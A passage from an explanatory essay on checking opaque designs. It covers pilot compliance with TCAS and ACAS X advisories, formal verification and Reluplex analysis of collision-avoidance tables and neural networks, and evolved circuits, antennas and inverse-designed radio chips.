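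Radar records suggest that pilots often don't respond as the systems assume. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski analysed nine million flight hours for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. They classified 38% of advisories as followed and 58% as ignored or flown in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers, puts the share of opposite manoeuvres in the study at 34%.

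Late responses may explain part of the shortfall. A pilot in level flight who waits the assumed 5 seconds and then accelerates as the system expects reaches 1,500 ft per minute after about 8 seconds. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) uses that as the shortest duration in its categories for assessing responses. After 12 seconds many more pilots were complying, although almost a third of advisories were still flown incorrectly. But late responses don't explain all of it. FlightGlobal reports that compliance with "climb" and "descend" never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted, and that about half of pilots failed to reach the required rate despite a generous margin.

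Pilots report better compliance than radar data shows. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* describes a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported not following 15% of advisories and doing the opposite in 6%. The two results measure different things, because a pilot who climbed too gently may count as non-compliant on radar but remember obeying. The most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft.

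That is a real check, and pilots can usually do it in time, but they see where the intruder is now, while the advisory depends on where it will be in 20 seconds. Experience may also mislead pilots into thinking that advisories are safe to ignore. More than 80% of recorded TCAS advisories in the United States came during normal operations, many of them between aircraft that intended to pass 500 ft apart. When a pilot ignores such an advisory, nearly always nothing happens. Cutting unnecessary advisories, as ACAS X does, could therefore raise compliance with the necessary ones, but showing this would require records from aircraft in service.

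EUROCONTROL acknowledges that it can't determine directly from its study whether the poor responses made flying less safe. But it found cases in which those responses could have left a conflict unresolved, and it regards opposite responses as the most serious.

### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, two aircraft equipped with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had advised one crew to climb and the other to descend. An air traffic controller told the first crew to descend, and their pilot did. The second crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that one aircraft was not complying and reversing the other's advisory to a climb. Its rules didn't allow that reversal, and engineers later changed them.

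Neither crew could have checked the advice by studying the other aircraft's path, because the right direction for each depended on what the other would do. TCAS coordinates the advisories by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. This works only if both crews obey, and a controller who doesn't know about the advisories can tell a crew to do the opposite. Crews needed to know in advance whether to follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted.

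The accident also shows why a designer shouldn't simply minimise reversals. Pilots find them surprising and confusing, but a reversal could have saved both aircraft. It would have been acceptable under the rule Holland and colleagues used, because the other aircraft had moved dangerously after the first advisory. Their infinite penalty applies only from the second reversal on, so ACAS X could still have made the first. This ban on further reversals could do harm if the disobedient crew changed their minds after the first one and began to climb, because the system would then need to reverse again and couldn't. That sequence seems much rarer than a series of reversals caused by noise, so the ban is probably justified.

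### Letting the autopilot respond

If pilots respond late or not at all, an obvious remedy is to let the aircraft respond by itself. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to do so partly because it feared pilots would react slowly or wrongly. Airbus says its autopilot function helps crews follow advisories more precisely.

An automatic response could also make the advice less strange. In the climbing example, if the aircraft responds after 1 second, a descent leaves a gap of 195 ft and a climb leaves 200 ft. A table computed for such a short delay could recommend the descent that pilots prefer, with a gap only 5 ft smaller. This would require a new table, because one designed for a 5-second delay would still recommend the climb.

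In *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues compared manual and automatic responses at NASA in 2023. Twelve helicopter pilots flew a simulator with a version of ACAS X that can also advise turns. Each pilot faced ten conflicts responding by hand and ten with the automatic system responding. The automatic system began to manoeuvre within 1 second. Pilots responding by hand took about 2 seconds on average to begin, and 2.7 seconds when the advisory was to climb or descend. There were no near collisions in either condition, and seven of the twelve pilots preferred the automatic response. The automatic system's speed advantage would probably be larger in real flight, because these pilots knew that every encounter would bring an advisory.

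The pilots could take over, and did in 8 of the 120 automatic encounters, most often because they were too close to the ground. This version of ACAS X had no information about terrain. Across the whole study, pilots deliberately disobeyed 20 advisories, half of them because a descent was taking the aircraft too low. Because the pilots could see the ground, they could act within seconds on information the planner lacked. An automatic response with no override would have removed that check. Adding terrain data would remove this reason for an override, but designers can't be sure they have thought of every other reason.

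Automating the response doesn't necessarily make pilots accept crossings either. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots fully complied in 68% of test runs. An automatic response raised that share overall but greatly lowered compliance with a crossing climb. Perhaps pilots took back control when they saw their aircraft begin to climb towards another one.

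### Checking the advice before the flight

A pilot doesn't have time to examine the reasons for an advisory, so most of the checking has to happen earlier. The table is hard to read directly because it holds a few hundred megabytes of expected costs with no explanations. Engineers instead plot the recommended advisory for each altitude difference and time to passing. The odd climb and the delay became visible in these plots. Engineers can also calculate the chance of a near collision from all 8.7 million situations in under a minute. Estimating it by random simulation would take 100 days at one second per situation.

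All these calculations rely on the same model of how aircraft move, so the team also replayed recorded encounters and examined hundreds of them by hand. That work exposed the repeated reversals. Inspecting individual cases found a fault that a good average could have hidden, and once the team had described the fault in general terms, a program could search for it in every recorded encounter. (Other researchers have since looked for counterexamples and formal proofs.)

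Pilots can also do some of their checking in advance by practising unusual advisories until they know what to do. Pritchett and Fleming found that training was effective, whereas changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. But pilots get the least practice with the advisories that most need it. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots train for crossings only about 30% of the time, and that pilots whose training advisories come without warning tend to react better in real flight.

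### Approval and use

ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS on airliners. An FAA technical standard for it took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs under the old standard. In September 2023, Maggard reported for the FAA in *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023) that nobody had applied for certification under the new standard. US operating rules already allowed both systems, while Europe still required TCAS.

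The European Union has since changed its law. FlightGlobal reports that aircraft authorised to carry more than 19 passengers, or with a take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes, may now carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1. The two systems can coordinate their advisories and use familiar displays, so airlines don't all have to switch at the same time.

As of 2026, ACAS Xa is legal in the US and Europe, but it is unclear whether any airliner uses it in regular service. US legislation is still in progress. In March 2026, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS to HR 7613* (2026), a draft amendment to an aviation bill, included sections on collision prevention systems and on collision avoidance for helicopters and similar aircraft. Until many airliners use ACAS Xa, the evidence that pilots will trust it more than TCAS comes from simulations, most of which assume that the pilot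 always obeys.

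## Checking the collision-avoidance tables and networks

The replays and simulations in the previous section covered only encounters that radar had recorded or a random generator had produced. Formal verification is meant to cover every case in a defined set. Researchers write down how aircraft move and what counts as a collision, then either prove that certain advice can't lead to a collision or find a counterexample, a situation in which it does.

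In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) did this for one version of the ACAS X table. The table divides the possible situations into more than 29 million regions, so putting all of it into a proof was impractical. Instead, they first proved, without using the table, in which situations each advisory is safe, and then looked up whether the table gives that advisory in those situations.

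The proof doesn't use the table's costs or probabilities, so it gives the verifier a second description of flight that doesn't simply repeat the planner's errors. It also leaves speeds, delays and accelerations as symbols, so engineers can reuse it when they compute a new table.

### The region where an advisory is safe

In the model, both aircraft fly straight at constant horizontal speed, and the intruder's vertical speed never changes. A pilot who receives a "climb" advisory responds within a set delay, accelerating upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate. During the delay, the pilot may do anything within set limits, including accelerating downwards.

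The limits for a near collision form a flat cylinder around the aircraft, 500 ft in radius and reaching 100 ft above and below it. After a "climb" advisory, every pilot who obeys flies on or above the lowest permitted path. If an intruder stays below the cylinder all along that path, no pilot who obeys the advisory will have a near collision with it.

For a pilot who reacts at once, let *v* be the aircraft's present climb rate, *u* the advised rate and *a* the acceleration, all measured relative to the intruder. The lowest path is

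height(t) = vt + ½at² until the climb rate reaches u, and ut − (u − v)² / 2a after that

Suppose the intruder is now *r* feet away horizontally and *h* feet above the aircraft, and the horizontal gap is closing at *c* feet per second. The advisory is safe if, at every future time t,

|r − ct| > 500 or h < height(t) − 100

For "descend" and "do not climb" the picture is upside down. The highest permitted path matters, and the intruder has to stay above it.

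Testing every future time for billions of situations would take too long. Jeannin and colleagues therefore also expressed the boundary of each region as a formula that needs only ordinary arithmetic. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with separate decisions, to prove that the two versions are equivalent. They also proved that no near collision can happen in the model while every advisory satisfies the condition.

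### Advice that a later advisory can correct

When the researchers showed their first results to the designers of ACAS X, the designers objected that the condition was too strict. ACAS X starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if necessary, so a first advisory such as "do not climb" can be sensible even if following it forever would end in a collision.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore added a weaker condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. To test this, they calculate the lowest and highest positions that a pilot following the first advisory could have reached when the next one takes effect. A first advisory to climb passes if the strongest further climb would clear the intruder from the lowest position, or if the strongest descent would clear it from the highest.

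### Billions of counterexamples

The table stores scores for 648,591,384,375 situations. These are all the combinations of 45 relative altitudes, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 101 distances, 187 closing speeds, 37 angles and 33 states of the previous advisory. Ten computers with 48 cores each took about 8 days to check them.

A situation counted as a counterexample only if the table's advice failed the condition and some other advisory passed it. The researchers counted separately the situations in which no advisory passed, since nobody can blame the table for those. They repeated the count for 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, which is why the results are ranges:

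| Condition | Counterexamples | Situations where no advisory passes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| Safeable | 32 to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The 2016 paper restricts the "safe" count to about 196 billion situations in which no advisory was yet in force, and roughly 8% of these were counterexamples. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper by the same group, reports 15.2 billion counterexamples for a pilot who takes 3 seconds to respond. Its share is lower, at 2.3%, because it is a percentage of all 648 billion situations. The safeable counterexamples are between 0.005% and 0.14% of the full table.

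These percentages count each stored situation once, however rare it is in real traffic, so they don't measure the chance of a collision. Some of the situations involve aircraft climbing at 10,000 ft per minute.

The counts are also a poor guide to how good the table is. For pilots who hardly change their vertical speed before responding, the number of safeable counterexamples falls from 266 million with an immediate response to 32 million with a 5-second delay. The number falls because a longer delay leaves more situations that no advisory can resolve, and these don't count against the table.

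Many of the 15 billion cases are not real dangers. The researchers turned some of them into test encounters for the full system, which resolved many by issuing a second advisory. Others arise only if the pilot accelerates hard in the wrong direction before obeying, which is possible but unlikely. The conditions are also sufficient for safety but not necessary, so advice that fails them doesn't always lead to a near collision.

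Even a real failure can be slight. In one published case, an intruder is 150 ft away horizontally and 1,000 ft above, descending at 3,000 ft per minute, and ACAS X gives no advisory. If the pilot happens to start climbing and one second later receives an order to descend, the aircraft end up 484 ft apart horizontally and 99.84 ft apart vertically about half a minute later. Both distances are barely inside the limits for a near collision.

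The table may also reflect information that the proof leaves out, because it averages over what intruders are likely to do. For example, an aircraft that is descending fast may be more likely to level off than to keep descending. Advice that fails against an intruder that never levels off could still be the best on average. The researchers accept this, so a counterexample needs a closer look before anyone calls it a fault.

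### An advisory that removes 500 feet of separation

One counterexample can be worked through by hand. Two aircraft are flying straight towards each other, 4,000 ft apart and closing at 200 ft per second, so they will pass in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 ft higher and descending at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 ft per minute, or 33 ft per second, and the table advises "do not climb".

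If the pilot ignores this and keeps climbing, the aircraft gains 33 × 20 = 660 ft. The intruder comes down to 600 − 25 × 20 = 100 ft above the aircraft's starting altitude. They pass 560 ft apart.

If the pilot obeys at once, the aircraft slows its climb at a quarter of gravity, which is about 8 ft per second every second. It levels off after about 4 seconds, having gained 33² / (2 × 8) ≈ 68 ft. The intruder still comes down to 100 ft, so they pass only 32 ft apart. A slower response can make things worse:

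| Pilot's response | Altitude gained when the aircraft pass | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the advisory | 660 ft | 560 ft |
| obeys at once | 68 ft | 32 ft |
| obeys after 1 second | 101 ft | 1 ft |
| obeys after 5 seconds | 233 ft | 133 ft |

Even the 5-second response leads to a near collision. The aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally 2.5 seconds before they pass, when the vertical gap is only 70 ft. An advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more would have kept the vertical gap above 270 ft throughout. All these figures assume that ACAS X doesn't change its advice later.

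The 2015 paper describes a similar "do not climb" case, in which the team traced the advice mainly to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the two aircraft would pass. Such an error could matter here too. If the system expected the aircraft to pass after 10 seconds, continuing to climb would put them at 330 ft and 350 ft, only 20 ft apart, while levelling off would leave them 282 ft apart. "Do not climb" would be the right advice for that expected encounter, even though the model's estimate of the timing was wrong.

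In the previous section, an advisory to climb through an intruder's altitude was correct even though it looked wrong. Here the intruder is above, so an advisory to stop climbing looks cautious, and a pilot would have little reason to question it. An overseer who checked only strange-looking advisories would miss this one.

Jeannin and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the similar case had prompted improvements to the timing estimates. In 2016 they added that the developers had independently found the fault in the 4,000 ft encounter through simulation and were correcting it. The proof's advantage over simulation is that it covers every stored situation, including those a simulation is unlikely to sample.

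A second advisory cannot correct some faults. In a safeable counterexample, two aircraft are descending 300 ft apart vertically and 1,500 ft apart horizontally, and the gap is closing at only 90 ft per second. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain a descent of 2,000 ft per minute. The strongest advisory it can issue afterwards is a descent of 2,500 ft per minute, which gains less than 50 ft before the aircraft come within range. If ACAS X had first advised "Do not descend", a later advisory could still have kept the aircraft safely apart. The researchers gave such cases to the designers as stress tests.

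### Between the stored situations

Real encounters almost never match a stored situation exactly, so in flight ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding ones. As a result, it can give advice that isn't the best at any of them. Suppose three advisories have these expected costs at two neighbouring points:

| | First point | Halfway | Second point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Descend | 10 | 5 | 0 |
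| Level off | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A check of the two stored points would examine "climb" at the first and "descend" at the second, but would miss "level off", which the system advises halfway between them. Jeannin and colleagues describe their comparison as a thorough test of the table but do not call it a verification. They proposed extending it to whole regions by proving that no unsafe advisory can have the best score anywhere in a region.

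They also suggested using the safe regions in the system itself. Developers could compute the table with a penalty large enough to rule out advice outside the regions, or the aircraft could check each advisory in flight and replace any that fails. The in-flight check would also cover situations that fall between those stored in the table. If it enforced the strict condition, it would reject the mild first advisories that the designers wanted to keep, and pilots would probably get more disruptive orders. The safeable condition therefore seems the better one to enforce.

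### A two-gigabyte table in three megabytes

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, can advise turns. Researchers studying it worried that a table of more than 2 gigabytes might not fit in certified flight computers, so they tried training a neural network to reproduce the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that 45 networks, together taking up less than 3 megabytes, could replace it.

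The system has one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives a score to each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no action, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

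Compressing the table into a network adds a new source of error. Each table entry is the best action according to the planner's model, but a network only approximates the entry, and a small error can swap two advisories with nearly equal scores. A network may also respond unexpectedly to inputs that fall between its training examples. However, its scores vary smoothly, and Katz and colleagues mention that it sometimes did better than the table for that reason.

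Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because any number of simulations leaves some situations untested.

### How Reluplex searches a network

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 units that compute max(0, x), which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Someone who knew which units were passing on their input and which were giving zero could reduce the network to a set of linear equations and solve them with a standard method called simplex. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of these two states, which is a 91-digit number.

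Reluplex avoids most of this. An engineer states a property, such as "if the intruder is directly ahead, the network never outputs 'clear of conflict'", and the program searches for an input that violates it. The program treats each unit as two numbers, one before the max operation and one after, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, unit on and unit off, only after the same unit has needed five repairs.

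Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x and two hidden units, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output is their sum. Suppose we ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output of at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every number at zero. The output is then too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The sum now requires the first unit to give 0.5, but the number going into that unit is still zero. Reluplex raises that number to 0.5, which forces the input x to be 0.5. The second unit then receives −0.5 and correctly gives zero. All the numbers are now consistent, so Reluplex has found a suitable input without splitting any unit into cases.

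The same inputs can't produce an output above 1, because the first unit gives at most 1 and the second never receives a positive number, so it always gives zero. Reluplex reaches such conclusions by narrowing the possible range of each number. On the ACAS Xu networks, after Reluplex had split about 10% of the units into cases, this narrowing often determined which case applied to each of the others.

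The search therefore ends when the program finds an input that breaks the property, proves that no such input exists, or runs out of time.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on most of the 45 networks and others on a single one. These seven show the range of results:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a set level | proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
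| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | proved for 1 network, broken by 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | both proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | broken |

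Checking the last property revealed a fault. The network's output differed from the table's, a discrepancy that simulations had already shown. Katz and colleagues said retraining would address it.

The 35 failures arose because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they sometimes continue a turn even when the intruder is far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, which means that the specification had been wrong. Verification can't settle whether a behaviour is acceptable, and deciding this after seeing the failures is uncomfortable because a developer could excuse almost any result in the same way. The decision would be more convincing if somebody outside the project had judged whether a needless turn was harmless.

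The proofs could also be wrong because of rounding errors. To save time, Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and small errors can build up over millions of steps. The program measures the accumulated error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues say that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They hoped that later versions would produce proofs that another program could check.

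Researchers are still building on the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends it to convolutional networks, the kind that KataGo uses to read the board.

### Running the network in flight

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision, but a drone makes one every second, and a series of sensible-looking decisions can still end in a collision, as the ten reversals in the previous section nearly did. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore checked the networks in a closed loop, where each advisory turns the aircraft and the new position determines the next advisory.

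The researchers worked backwards from the collisions. They divided all the ways two aircraft can be too close into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speeds, heading and last command. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and kept only the positions from which the networks would have given that command. They repeated this second by second. If no possible earlier position remains, that collision can't happen. If the earlier positions include aircraft more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system isn't yet active, a route to a collision exists.

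Bak and Tran rounded each position, speed and heading before passing it to the network, to keep the number of cases manageable. The rounding itself might cause a collision, so they replayed each collision with the original networks. When a replay had no collision, they made the rounding finer and searched again.

The researchers had set out to prove the system safe, but when they tested the original networks, their search usually found a collision in less than a minute. In one case, a drone flying at 140 ft per second meets an intruder flying at 1,113 ft per second. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the drone is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this, though the developers would probably have to retrain the networks.

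In a more worrying case, a fast intruder approached from behind while the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path. Based on Bak and Tran's starting positions and speeds, the two would have passed more than 4,200 ft apart if the drone had flown straight. Instead, the network issued right-turn commands for almost a minute, which brought the drone back into the intruder's path and within 254 ft of the intruder. A person watching would have seen the drone turn towards danger for no visible reason. They would have been right to stop it and, unlike with most advisories to airline pilots, would have had time to do so.

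Bak and Tran suggest that a third collision resulted from how the system measures direction. The scale runs from −180 to 180 degrees, so when the intruder passed directly behind the drone, its measured direction jumped from one end to the other although it had hardly moved. Just then, shortly before the collision, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. If they are right, the fault is in how the engineers represented direction to the network, and averages over many flights wouldn't have revealed it.

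These were early prototype networks, so the results don't show that every later version of ACAS Xu is unsafe. They also don't show that compression caused each collision. A slow drone has no more room to avoid an intruder that appears at ten nautical miles when it follows the table than when it follows the networks. Engineers would have to run the table through the same encounter to find out where a fault came from.

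### What random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran also ran batches of 1.5 million simulations from randomly chosen starting positions, with exact sensors. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When they were changing altitude relative to each other, the average was 0.07. At that rate, a batch has about a 93% chance of containing no near collisions, so anybody relying on one batch would probably conclude that the system was safe.

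Even 100 batches missed the more extreme cases. Among collisions at the same altitude, the slowest intruder in the simulations flew at 928 ft per second, whereas the backward search found a collision with one flying at 390. Random encounters aren't typical traffic, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a real drone would be in danger. But they show that 150 million trials can miss a flaw that a search finds in a minute.

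The backward search did produce one proof, that the rounded system has no collisions when the drone's speed stays between 1,000 and 1,200 ft per second. The calculation covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. But 1,000 ft per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than an airliner cruises, so few drones could fly that fast. When Bak and Tran allowed speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft per second, they found a collision again.

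The proof covers the system with rounding, but not the original networks. An engineer could get around this by building the rounding into the drone, though its advice would be slightly worse. The drone's system would then behave like a large table again, and the proof would apply to it.

### Harsh and favourable assumptions

The three checks make different simplifications:

| | Table check (Jeannin and colleagues) | Reluplex (Katz and colleagues) | Closed-loop search (Bak and Tran) |
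|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | exact | not modelled | exact |
| Situations | stored points only | every input in a chosen region | all starting positions, after rounding |
| Intruder | flies straight, constant vertical speed | not modelled | flies straight at constant speed |
| Response to advice | anything within set limits | not modelled | immediate and exact |
| Length of time | whole encounter | one decision | whole encounter, checked once a second |

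The value of a result depends on whether its assumptions are harsh or favourable. Jeannin and colleagues assume a difficult pilot, so advice that passes their condition is safe with every pilot the model allows, but a failure may be a false alarm. Bak and Tran assume a perfect aircraft with perfect sensors. A collision under those conditions is hard to blame on the assumptions, but a proof of safety doesn't cover a slightly wrong sensor or a turn that starts two seconds late. An engineer should therefore start with favourable assumptions when looking for faults, but needs harsh ones to certify a system.

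Both models make the favourable assumption that the intruder flies straight, and the Überlingen collision shows how badly that assumption can fail. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer drop it in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). They treat the encounter as a game in which the second pilot may do anything within set limits, including making the conflict worse by mistake. They prove that, in certain regions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision.

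Such a proof needs a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft. It also shows only that an escape exists. To find out whether ACAS X would recommend that escape, engineers have to compare the new regions with the table again.

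## Circuits, antennas and detectors with parts nobody can explain

Engineers can test whether part of a strange device does nothing by removing it and measuring the device again. The results can be hard to interpret, as Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex found in the 1990s when he tried this on a small circuit that no person had designed.

### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by giving a steady 5 volts for one and a steady 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the tones would have made this trivial, but he provided no clock and no components outside the chip.

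The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of cells that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. Each cell normally carries out a simple logical operation. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner, where 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, so the cells had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than their own delays.

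*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the full search procedure, which was an evolutionary algorithm. It began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, played the two tones in ten half-second bursts in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The next generation kept the best string unchanged. The other 49 strings were bred from high-scoring parents, sometimes by combining two of them, and had an average of 2.7 bits changed at random. Each test took five seconds, and 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

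The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. After 2,550 generations the output was better, but its waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The last visible faults disappeared at around generation 4,100. The score depended only on the output voltage, so nothing confined the cells to the logical operations their makers intended. The cells are made of transistors, which can take any voltage between the two logic levels.

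### Fixing one cell at a time

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path of wires that could reach the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a path.

He then tested the cells themselves with a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed and tried another. At the end, 32 cells were still free.

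Some of those 32 had no path to the output. Fixing one of the unconnected cells in the top left corner caused only stray pulses or a slight delay, but fixing the one at the bottom right badly disrupted the circuit, even though nothing received that cell's output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

In the more dramatic popular version of the story, told in *On the Origin of Circuits* (sowbug, 2012), the circuit used 37 gates, and disabling any one of five disconnected cells stopped it from telling the tones apart. Thompson's own paper gives 32 cells and describes a severe effect for only one of the disconnected ones.

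Some cells in the top left corner had so little influence that holding any one of them constant made no measurable difference. By the time the program was holding all of them constant, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson had to step in and watch an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes.

Later analysis explained part of this. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the path of timing-critical signals, and changing those signals' delays in a simulation had much the same effect as holding the cells at a constant value. The researchers could not explain how the circuit measures time. The whole circuit is inactive while the input is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling, the output correctly reflects how long the input had been high. They ruled out stray pulses and self-heating. Their best guess was a slow build-up or loss of charge somewhere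 in the chip, but neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

### Changing the temperature and the chip

During the experiment the chip's case was at 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated it to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones became unsteady, spending a small fraction of the time at the wrong voltage. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, says the circuit worked only in the lab's specific temperature conditions. That is fair if "worked" means "worked perfectly", but the circuit didn't stop completely outside that range.

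Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%, although another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score. Another 100 generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

None of this contradicts the original score, which covered only one corner of one chip in one room. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He hoped, but was not certain, that this would produce circuits that worked on any chip of that type.

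### Code that does nothing

Researchers use similar procedures to evolve computer programs, which often fill up with instructions that have no effect, such as adding zero or calculating a value that nothing uses. Evolved circuits have idle parts too. *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity* (2017) reports that they typically use far fewer gates than are available.

One theory is that idle code protects a good program from random damage. Suppose a program needs only ten instructions to work, and each copy of it undergoes exactly one random change. If the program contains only those ten, every copy is damaged. If it also contains 90 idle instructions, only 10% of copies are damaged on average, so the padded program leaves more intact copies and takes over the population.

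This depends on how the changes happen. If each instruction has a 1% chance of changing, all ten working instructions survive in about 90% of copies, however much padding surrounds them. Thompson's strings had a fixed length, so they could gain this protection only by having fewer working bits. About 7% of mutated copies would have escaped harm if all 1,800 bits had mattered, compared with about 42% if only 32% had mattered, in line with his 32 working cells. Thompson thought this might be one reason why the circuit used so few cells.

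A rival theory explains the long programs by counting, without assuming that idle instructions protect the working ones. There are 184,756 ways to scatter ten identical idle instructions among ten working ones while keeping the working ones in order, and every one of these programs scores the same as the short original. A search that wanders among equally good programs will therefore tend to end up with long ones, because there are more of them.

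A third theory concerns procedures that cut out and paste in whole blocks of code. Cutting a block is harmless only if all of it was idle, which limits how long a harmless cut can be, but a block of any length can be pasted into an idle stretch without harm. The surviving copies therefore tend to have gained more code than they lost.

These explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions. Padding gives no protection if each instruction changes independently at a fixed rate, so growth under those conditions would suggest that protection isn't the whole explanation. Under all three theories, the idle code has no role in the task, so an overseer who finds it has no reason to suspect a hidden purpose. Deleting it from a finished program is safe, though doing so could slow progress if someone plans to keep evolving the program.

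### An antenna that engineers could measure

NASA's three small ST5 satellites, launched in 2006, carried antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Each antenna consisted of a few short wires bent at odd angles, like a damaged paper clip.

Engineers could test whether the antenna was good without explaining its bends. The specification set how strongly it had to transmit in each direction at the mission's frequencies, and engineers can measure this by turning the antenna in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves. A bent-wire antenna has no hidden internal state, and its signal strength varies smoothly with direction, so surprises between the measured angles are unlikely. Thompson's circuit also passed direct measurement, but small changes in its surroundings could alter its behaviour.

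Measuring the antenna directly still shows only whether it meets the specification. During development, NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit, so the antenna had to cover different directions. The first design was no longer suitable, and the team evolved another.

### Radio chips that look random

*Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains how chip designers usually design the metal structures that guide high-frequency signals around a chip. They start from a standard layout and adjust its dimensions through slow parameter sweeps or expert judgement. A group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton instead starts from the behaviour it wants, expressed as scattering parameters. These describe how much of a signal entering at one connection comes out at each of the others. A neural network predicts how a given shape will behave, so the group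 can search through many shapes without simulating each one in full.

The group's *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024) reports that the method produces designs in minutes and covers broadband circuits as well as single components. Sengupta said the designs look randomly shaped, and Live Science took the title of its article, *Humans cannot really understand them*, from his comment on them.

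Removing parts is less informative here because the shape has no obvious parts. An engineer could fill in or cut away one small patch of metal at a time, but most patches would probably have a slight effect at many frequencies, so sorting them into necessary and ornamental would not explain the design. It makes more sense to test the chip like the ST5 antenna, by measuring it at every connection across the whole frequency range. A structure nobody understands might still depend on exact dimensions that a factory can't reproduce. Another group has since addressed this problem for 3D-printed microwave devices. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* claims that the group's machine-designed devices keep performing well despite small manufacturing variations. Other laboratories could check this by printing and measuring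 several copies.

### Detectors for gravitational waves

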